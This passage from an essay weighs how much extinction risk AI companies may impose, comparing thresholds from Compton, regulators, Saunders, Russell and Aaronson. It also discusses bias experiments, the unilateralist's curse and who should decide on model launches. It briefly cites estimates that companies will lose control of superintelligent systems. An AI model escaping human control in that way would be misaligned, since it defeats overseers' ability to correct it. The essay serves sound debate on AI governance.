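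The survey dates from 2023, and AI has advanced a lot since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This suggests concern is widespread, but researchers could want to slow down whether they think the risk is high or fairly low.

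For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of experts estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. They answered once assuming that AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, and once assuming that it can by then match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. A company trying to build superintelligence should use the second set of answers.

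| Whose estimate | What happens | By when | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills everyone | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | No date | 25% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026 (median), slow progress | AI kills over a tenth of humanity | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
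| Expert panel, 2026 (median), rapid progress | AI kills over a tenth of humanity | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% |

Individual experts disagree much more than these averages suggest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, puts the risk at 10–20%, but adds that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess", as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports.

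The guesswork matters less when m is large. If m is 1,000, the ceiling is 0.1% at most, and Hubinger's estimate would have to be at least a hundred times too high for the companies to be below that ceiling. If m is 10 and AI would save everyone, the ceiling is 9%. Reasonable people could then put the risk above or below the ceiling, and nobody can estimate the risk accurately enough to show who is right.

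Although Hubinger's figure covers the whole industry, each company could still exceed its own ceiling. If five companies contributed equally to a 10% risk, each would add about 2.1%, well under 9%, but would also contribute only about a fifth of the benefit. With q at 0.2 and m at 10, each company's ceiling would be just under 2%.

### Compton's three in a million

People have tried before to set a limit on the risk of ending the world. In 1942, a small group of physicists in Berkeley was discussing nuclear weapons when Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the air and burn the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer was worried enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton.

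In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. By her account, he would have stopped the bomb project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculations came out slightly lower. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times stricter. Buck also quoted Compton as saying it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

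Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, denied that there had been any such gamble. He wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere. Bethe had calculated in 1942 that the reaction was extremely unlikely, and Emil Konopinski later confirmed this in more detail. According to Bethe, Compton kept worrying because he had not seen these calculations.

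Häggström is less reassured, because Konopinski's report ends by calling further work "highly desirable". The report is dated 1946, a year after the first test, but it is probably a better guide to how sure the physicists were than what Bethe remembered decades later. In any case, it is doubtful that anyone used three in a million as a rule for deciding whether to go ahead.

Three in a million is still worth considering as a proposed threshold. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of that size meant about 7,000 expected deaths. With m at 1,000, the bomb would have had to save about seven million lives to justify the risk. That might have been a reasonable hope while Germany seemed likely to build a bomb first, but Germany had surrendered two months before the test.

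The physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that they lose control of a superintelligent system. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* reports that he calculated it at 90%. The comparison with the atomic bomb is useful, but it overstates how well AI companies can calculate their risk. Hans Bethe could use known facts about how nitrogen nuclei collide to work out whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, while there is no comparable theory of how a superintelligent system would behave.

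### What safety regulators tolerate

Regulators have set numerical limits on industrial risk for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) finds that many of them accept a one in a million chance per year of killing any particular person. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has suggested an upper limit of one in 10,000 a year for members of the public who bear a risk for society's benefit. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, roughly 100 times the British upper limit.

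These limits concern the danger to one person, so they don't distinguish between a factory that endangers its neighbours and a technology that endangers everyone. Regulators therefore set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once, and these differ greatly. For the transport of dangerous substances, British regulators considered a yearly chance of one in 10,000 of killing 1,000 people unacceptable, and one in a million acceptable. Swiss regulators, who were dealing with tunnels and fixed installations, considered even one in a billion unacceptable, which is a thousandth of the risk the British accepted.

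If the British upper limit shrank in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for killing eight billion people would be one in 80 billion a year. Nobody designed the rule for extinction, and no company could show that it met such a limit. But the calculation suggests that people who accept ordinary safety rules can't easily regard a risk of several per cent as normal.

Between the upper and lower limits, British law requires a company to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". The company may stop adding precautions only when more would cost grossly more than they are worth. This approach combines an absolute limit, above which no saving can justify the risk, with something like a multiplicative threshold, which gives safety more weight than money below that limit. The same structure would suit AI, because a company could not then justify an extreme risk by promising an even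 more extreme benefit.

A limit also has to be stricter when it covers fewer dangers. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and the blast). They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. An AI company that allowed a 1% risk each from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would be accepting a total risk of about 3%.

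Few AI companies have published limits of this kind. Their safety frameworks mostly specify which capabilities would require extra safeguards, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) observes that companies tend to consider whether a model could cause great harm without estimating how likely this is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) likewise finds that industry practices often conflict with established risk management. The lack of numerical limits is partly excusable, because it is much easier to test a model's abilities than to estimate the probability of harm. A strict numerical limit would also tempt a company to produce a low estimate. The 2024 paper therefore recommends using numerical limits to inform decisions but not to determine them.

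### Saunders's margin of ten to one

William Saunders worked on OpenAI's safety teams for three years and later resigned because he had lost trust in its leaders. He argues in *Principles for the AGI race* that nobody should impose a significant risk on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not be enough, but ten times as large might be.

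This is the multiplicative rule with m at 10, but Saunders wants the margin because the calculation could be wrong, a reason a consequentialist could also accept. A threshold deontologist needs a margin for error as well as a margin for the wrongness of killing. If each is ten to one, the benefits have to be a hundred times the harms, and the maximum permissible risk for a company that would save everyone falls from 9% to 1%.

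Saunders also considers the first atomic test. He could accept it as it happened, because the evidence that the atmosphere would not ignite was overwhelming, but he thinks a one in 1,000 chance of doom would likely have been too high. That judgment is consistent with his margin if the test could be expected to save fewer than about 23 million people, then 1% of humanity.

Some readers objected that a margin of ten to one would cripple responsible actors, because an honest company that applied it might never do anything seriously risky, while less careful companies carried on. One of these critics allowed that a rule that restrictive might still be a good one, which seems right when the act is endangering everyone alive.

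In reply, Saunders dropped the ten to one margin for risks of extinction and suggested requiring about 95% confidence that an action does more good than harm, after allowing for one's own bias. This could mean being 95% sure that the risk is worth taking, which could be quite strict. It could also mean a 95% chance that things turn out well, which would permit a 5% chance of killing everyone, much more than the one in 1,000 that worried him about the atomic test.

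### Limits proposed for AI

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, wants developers to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them. In *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Koch reports Russell's suggestion that people might accept a one in 100 million risk of extinction from AI, similar to the risk from an asteroid. Koch also reports that some chief executives acknowledge a risk closer to one in ten, which is ten million times higher.

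The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is far more permissive. He calls the highest risk of extinction a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter", and gives his own as 2%. In Häggström's summary, Aaronson would accept this risk because humanity already faces many other dangers and AI might save it from them.

The ceiling formula makes these numbers easier to compare. The last column gives the value of m that would produce each limit if success saved everyone.

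| Limit | Highest risk | Average deaths among eight billion people | Implied m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | 2% | 160 million | 49 |
| Saunders, on the atomic test | Below 0.1% | Below 8 million | Above 999 |
| Compton, according to Buck | 3 in a million | 24,000 | About 333,000 |
| Russell | 1 in 100 million | 80 | About 100 million |

Aaronson's limit implies a ratio close to Nagel's suggested fifty lives to one. Russell's is so strict that hardly any benefit could matter. If a launch really would save everyone alive from an early death, 80 expected deaths would be a weak reason to forbid it. Russell's limit makes more sense if the same benefits would still be available after a few years of safety research.

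If the companies' own staff are right, the companies exceed even Aaronson's limit. Hubinger's estimate is more than five times that limit. The median researcher's estimate is two and a half times the limit, although it includes disempowerment. LeCun could consistently accept AI development under Aaronson's limit or the one in 1,000 that Saunders mentions, but even he would need a much more precise estimate than "below 0.01%" to show that the risk met Compton's limit or Russell's.

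Aaronson's 2% is also a limit for AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying it separately to each new model, since the risks of repeated releases add up.

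## Who should judge whether a threshold has been passed?

A limit such as Aaronson's 2% or Russell's one in 100 million is useful only if somebody estimates the risk and compares it to the limit. At present, the company that wants to launch usually does both.

A company can pass its own test without lying. Suppose an unbiased assessor would put the risk of extinction at 3%, the share of people the launch would save at 20%, and m at 20. The ceiling is about 1%, so the launch is clearly impermissible. Now suppose the company shades each number in its own favour by a factor of 1.5. The risk becomes 2%, the share saved becomes 30%, and m falls to about 13. The ceiling rises to 2.2%, and the launch passes. Nobody can measure any of these numbers well enough to prove the company wrong.

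A threshold leaves much more room for wishful thinking than an absolute prohibition does, because someone who may kill in an emergency has a reason to exaggerate one. This is most dangerous when that person would profit from the act and other people would suffer most of the harm. An AI company's staff would die in a human extinction too, which should make them careful, but they would also get much of the money and credit if all went well.

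### Judging for one's own side

Experiments on bargaining show how much taking a side can distort a person's judgment. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, paired 98 business students as plaintiff and defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Both sides read the same 27 pages of evidence and guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading them. Although accurate guesses earned a reward, in the pairs who received no special instructions the plaintiff's guess was on average about $21,800 higher than the defendant's, compared with the judge's actual award of $30,560.

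The pairs then had half an hour to settle, and each side lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes they took. Of the pairs without special instructions, 35% never settled.

In a 1995 version of the experiment, Babcock, Loewenstein and two colleagues told some pairs which side they were on only after they had read the evidence. Of those pairs, 6% failed to settle, compared with 28% of pairs who knew from the start. This suggests that people read evidence differently once they have a side. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) reports broadly similar results from repeating the experiment in a computer laboratory. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) also describes a field study that found the bias in pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

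Professionals whose job is to be impartial may do better, but they are not immune. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006) that professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, a process they call moral seduction. (This is the psychologist Don Moore, not the philosopher Michael Moore.)

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested 139 auditors from one of America's four largest accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and they approved its accounts 29% of the time. The other half imagined working for an outside investor and approved the accounts 21% of the time.

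That difference is modest, and a related difference in how the two groups valued items in the accounts was not statistically significant. But these auditors had unusually good reasons to be careful, because they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed after a criminal conviction, and the consent form told them the study was about bias.

In another of the experiments, members of the public advised either the buyer or the seller of a company. Each adviser then gave the researchers a private estimate of the company's value, and earned a bonus if it was close to the $14 million estimated by a panel of experts. The sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their estimates averaged $4.2 million less than the experts'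 figure.

Paying advisers a flat fee instead of a share of the outcome made no significant difference to their private estimates. Working for one side was enough to bias the estimates. The sums were only a few dollars, though, so the experiment doesn't show that shares worth millions would be harmless.

### Choosing not to know

People can also protect a convenient belief by not checking it. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, let participants choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. When they could see both amounts, 74% chose the equal split. In another version, the stranger's amounts were hidden. A coin toss determined whether taking the $6 left the stranger with $1 or $5, and participants could find out which by clicking a button at no cost. About 44% didn't click. When the hidden amounts were the same as in the first version, only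 37% chose the equal split.

Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether people had just been too lazy to click. Half of their 54 students only received money. The other half made the choices by opening folders instead of clicking, so that finding out took no more effort than not finding out, and the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. The share of fair choices still fell from 78% to 22%, although these percentages are rough with so few students.

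Later research mostly confirms the effect. *Ignorance by choice*, by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, combined 33,603 decisions from experiments of this kind and found that 40% of people avoided the information. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, by Grossman and Hua (2025), reports rates from 16% to 73% across 14 studies. It also lists experiments that found no effect, including some with Norwegian participants and some about donations. Not all of the ignorance is deliberate, since some participants weren't paying attention.

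An AI company has many chances to avoid or delay learning about a risk. It can skip an expensive test, run it after the launch date is fixed, or never ask the team most likely to object. Grossman and Hua describe a result that suggests a partial solution. Far fewer people stayed ignorant when they were shown the information unless they opted out. A rule that every dangerous-capability test goes ahead unless someone signs a refusal would work in the same way.

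### The most optimistic company

Even if nobody is biased and every company investigates the risk honestly, a problem remains if any one of them can act alone. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

Suppose that launching a system would be impermissible, but each company capable of launching it has an independent 10% chance of concluding that this is permissible and launching it. The chance that at least one of n companies launches is then 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

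| Companies judging separately | Chance of a wrongful launch |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

When each company decides for itself whether to launch, the one that launches will tend to be the one that underestimated the danger most. The companies that judged correctly can't prevent this by holding back. The more companies there are, the more likely it is that at least one will underestimate the danger and launch. This likelihood would rise less steeply than if their mistakes were independent, because the companies use similar methods and hire from the same universities.

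If five companies had to decide by majority vote, a wrongful launch would require at least three of them to make the same mistake, and the chance of one would fall from 41% to under 1%. Bostrom and his co-authors propose a remedy that is similar in spirit. Someone who is willing to act when equally informed people are not should take this as evidence that they are mistaken, and normally defer to the group.

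The blogger Scott Alexander (not the legal philosopher Larry Alexander) gives a similar reason in *What Deontological Bars?* (2026) for never assassinating an elected leader, even a terrible one. There is always some gun owner who thinks the current leader's policies will kill thousands. A few people may be able to predict that an assassination would turn out well, but many more wrongly think they can. The rule therefore has to apply to the good forecasters too.

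### How exceptions for torture spread

Governments have let officials break a serious constraint, the ban on torture, in emergencies. The usual justification is a ticking bomb that only a captured terrorist can locate. *In Defense of the Absolute Prohibition of Torture* (Mayerfeld, 2008) describes what happened when France used this argument in Algeria, Israel in the occupied territories, and the United States after 2001.

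The best figures on torture are from the Battle of Algiers in the 1950s. The political scientist Darius Rejali estimated that French forces tortured at least fifteen innocent people for every member of the Algerian independence movement. He found no ordinary soldier who described personally stopping a bomb in time by interrogating someone.

In 1999, Israel's High Court confirmed that torture was illegal but left open the possibility that an interrogator on trial could cite a ticking bomb as a defence. Officials then cited ticking bombs more often. A human rights group, the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel, followed the cases of eight Palestinians whom the security forces had tortured. In five cases, the government gave the stock reply that it had suspected an attack in the very near future. Prosecutors later charged four of these five, but none with plotting an attack due to happen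 after their arrest.

Mayerfeld thinks this spread is almost inevitable. A state that wants to torture competently in an emergency needs trained torturers and officials to supervise them. Those people have reason to use their skills and please their superiors, and each case becomes a precedent for torture in another with a slightly weaker justification.

Requiring permission from the top did not stop torture from spreading either. The lawyer Alan Dershowitz proposed that judges issue warrants for torture. Charles Fried points out in *Heaven* that the Bush administration's requirement was stricter, since approval for certain techniques came from the highest levels of government, and the practice spread anyway. Fried has given up his earlier exception for catastrophes, and now thinks that torture is wrong even if it averts a disaster and never spreads.

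Mayerfeld is an absolutist and chose campaigns that went badly. His claim that ticking-bomb cases don't occur covers only terrorism, and the German police who beat a kidnapper in 1988 did save a child. No one can know how much torture there would have been without an official excuse. But all three governments were democracies with courts and a free press, and none limited the exception to real emergencies.

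Launches are far rarer than interrogations and harder to hide. But the standard seems just as likely to fall gradually, because if one rival's progress counts as an emergency, the next rival's probably will too.

### Whose beliefs count?

Constraints are sometimes called deontological bars. Scott Alexander's post describes a dispute over them among people who worry about AI. Some campaigners for a pause in AI development suspect that a bar forbids supporting any company that might end the world, even the most careful one. Some people who work with AI companies suspect that a bar forbids certain kinds of mass campaigning, which may depend on empty slogans and attract violent people.

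The best rule he can find is that nobody should do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless so many others break the rule that keeping it means losing to them. The exception lets Ukraine keep an army, but it doesn't let him mislead his readers for the sake of a good charity, because other bloggers' lies won't ruin him if he stays honest. He concludes that neither side in the AI dispute is currently violating a moral prohibition, partly because tens of thousands of people already work for AI companies.

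He admits that this rule seems to permit becoming a concentration camp guard in order to be slightly less brutal than the other guards. He also can't say how badly someone has to be losing before the rule stops applying to them, which is the familiar problem of vague thresholds. Another objection is that an industry could exempt itself just by growing, since the norm against joining weakens as more people join.

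One respondent to the post argues that whether a bar applies to someone should depend on what that person believes. On this view, working for an AI company is forbidden only to someone who thinks the work is reasonably likely to cause great harm. If an employee sincerely thinks the company is safe, critics should challenge that belief instead of accusing the employee of crossing a bar. Otherwise, the respondent says, bars are just consequentialism in disguise.

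This is plausible as an account of blame. A nurse who gives a patient poison from a mislabelled bottle is not a murderer. But as a rule about who may endanger the public, it rewards convenient optimism. Suppose two engineers do the same job, and one has read the safety reports and puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%, while the other has avoided them and isn't worried. Under this rule, only the second may stay. A company whose staff all followed it would soon employ only people who weren't worried.

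It would be better to ask what the person would believe after looking at the evidence with reasonable care. That test would excuse an engineer who remained optimistic after a serious investigation, but not one who had avoided the reports. The public would still need protection from both, because an honest mistake would kill just as many people.

### Carlsmith's shares

Carlsmith's job at Anthropic came with an offer of shares in the company. When he announced the move, a reader asked why he was comfortable accepting them. The reader thought that, as a basic precaution, someone who helps shape a model should not stand to lose a fortune if they find it unsafe.

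An Anthropic employee who owns shares answered that they made almost no difference to his decisions. He couldn't remember ever thinking about their value when he argued internally for something that would cost the company money. He thought his colleagues' opinions and having a secure, prestigious job biased him far more. He also wanted to give the money from his shares to good causes. Another reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them.

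Don Moore and colleagues' experiments support both of them. As the employee would expect, working for one side biased the advisers more than how they were paid. But the advisers also greatly underestimated their own bias, so not noticing an influence is weak evidence that it isn't there. If nobody at the company can avoid being biased by colleagues, that is a reason to remove the sources of bias that staff can avoid.

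Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He pointed out that it needn't involve bias, since a shareholder might see the danger clearly and still prefer the money. But he cared about what the money could do for charity and for his own freedom and family. He decided to accept the shares for now and reconsider if his role or the situation changed.

Some arguments favor letting safety staff own shares. When employees who own shares urge colleagues to slow down, they can add that they will lose money too. If safety staff had to give up their shares without other pay, some researchers might choose to work on making models more powerful instead. Paying them the same total in cash would solve that problem. Another employee had promised to give away half of his shares. Such a promise helps less than it seems to, because a donor also wants the donation to be large.

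The conflict of interest is probably tolerable for most employees, but not for the few people who decide whether a model is too dangerous to launch. A judge may not hear a case about a company whose shares they own, and people don't take this rule as an insult to the judge's honesty.

### Who decides now

The leading companies have written frameworks for these decisions, and each company makes the final decision itself. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can accept or reject. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) leaves approval to the company's internal governance bodies.

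Saunders was at OpenAI when it drafted the first version of its framework. The draft defined a "Critical" level of risk, which included models that could cause millions of deaths, but did not rule out releasing models at that level. When staff objected, a senior executive asked whether they couldn't imagine a situation in which they would want to release one. OpenAI then promised not to release such models unless it could reduce the risk. The executive's question was reasonable as philosophy, since threshold deontologists can imagine such a situation, but it is alarming from someone who might decide that the situation had arrived.

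Anthropic promised in 2023 not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, partly because its competitors had not made the same commitment.

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model, choosing for itself when the delay would start and how long it would last. It also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. The median result of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

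Some of the people best placed to judge the danger don't make the decision. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some think the problem is fixable, and others want training to stop. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, which is a good reason for outsiders to examine models before release.

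Governments have some power to overrule the companies. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access...* (2026). But some lawyers argue that an exemption for research prevents the Commission from regulating how companies test unreleased models.

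Officially, companies in the United States can choose whether to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. But in June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for about three weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so the public couldn't tell what standard the administration applied.

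### Taking the decision away from the company

The simplest remedy is to make the company list the weaknesses in its own case. Babcock and colleagues asked some pairs to do this before they bargained. Only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, and the gap between their guesses shrank from about $21,800 to $4,700. Just telling people about the bias had no effect in the team's earlier research, because they expected it in their opponents but not in themselves. Appeals to conscience may not help either. In one experiment, people cheated less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments, but 25 later attempts to repeat it found no such benefit overall.

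A written case against launching would therefore be more useful than ethics training. But the students knew that a judge had already ruled. A company that faces no judge could list the weaknesses in its case for launching and then ignore them.

Like telling people their roles late, fixing a limit in advance makes a fair choice more likely, because people don't yet know how the limit will affect them. Saunders wants companies to write down the conditions under which they would stop racing and a plan for stopping. As Anthropic's experience shows, a limit that the company can rewrite gives little protection once keeping it becomes expensive. The limit needs to be in a law or licence that only someone else can change.

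Outside assessors can check whether a company has met the limit, provided the company doesn't choose and pay them. Auditors became more lenient when they merely imagined that the company had hired them. A flat fee would not solve this, since advisers on flat fees were also biased. A regulator should choose the assessors, and the companies could pay for them through a common fund.

The people who make the final decision should own no shares in the company. Saunders would also not rely only on people who have spent years making the system safe, because it is hard to do that work and also think critically about how the system might fail. They should give evidence, as a surgeon might at an inquiry into a new operation, but somebody else should decide.

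The public should have a say as well, since it bears most of the risk. Companies and governments may object that a public debate would reveal secrets. Saunders notes that the atomic bomb project was kept secret from most of Congress, and suggests asking people about hypothetical cases well before a real one arises. A legislature doesn't need to know how a model works to debate how much risk of extinction to accept in exchange for a cure for ageing.

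The strictest remedy is for companies to treat the constraint as absolute in practice. The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks that torture could be justified in a few imaginable cases, but that governments should ban it completely because they can't confine it to those cases. An AI company could likewise accept that a large enough emergency might justify endangering the public, but resolve never to act on its own judgment that one had occurred.

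This would be a bad rule for Janik, who has minutes to act and nobody to ask. If a company ever faced an emergency like that, following the rule might lead to many deaths. But training a frontier model takes months, and the company knows long beforehand that it will have to decide whether to launch, so it has time to ask.

### Can outsiders do better?

Outsiders know less about the models than the people who build them do, and they have biases of their own. Regulators may be too cautious, because they will be disgraced if they approve a model that causes a disaster, but hardly anyone will blame them if they delay a cure. Governments can be too lenient if they want powerful AI for their armies or fear that China will get it first. An assessor who has warned about AI for twenty years may find it hard to admit that a model is safe.

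The lack of knowledge is the easier problem to solve. A regulator with legal powers can inspect a model, read the company's test results and question its staff in private. The reports of alarm inside Anthropic and OpenAI also suggest that knowing more about a model doesn't reliably make people more willing to release it.

A panel of people with different biases would be a better replacement for a biased company than a single biased regulator, and it should publish its reasons. It should not need unanimity to approve a launch, because any one member could then wrongly block it, which is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. If a launch is permissible and each of five independent assessors has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 41% chance that at least one will block it. A majority vote would reduce the chance of a wrongful block to under 1%, as it does for wrongful approvals.

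Even a good panel will sometimes refuse a launch that it should have allowed, and if Bostrom is right about the benefits, people will die during the delay. That harm is serious, but extinction is permanent, while the panel can look at new evidence and reverse its refusal a year later.
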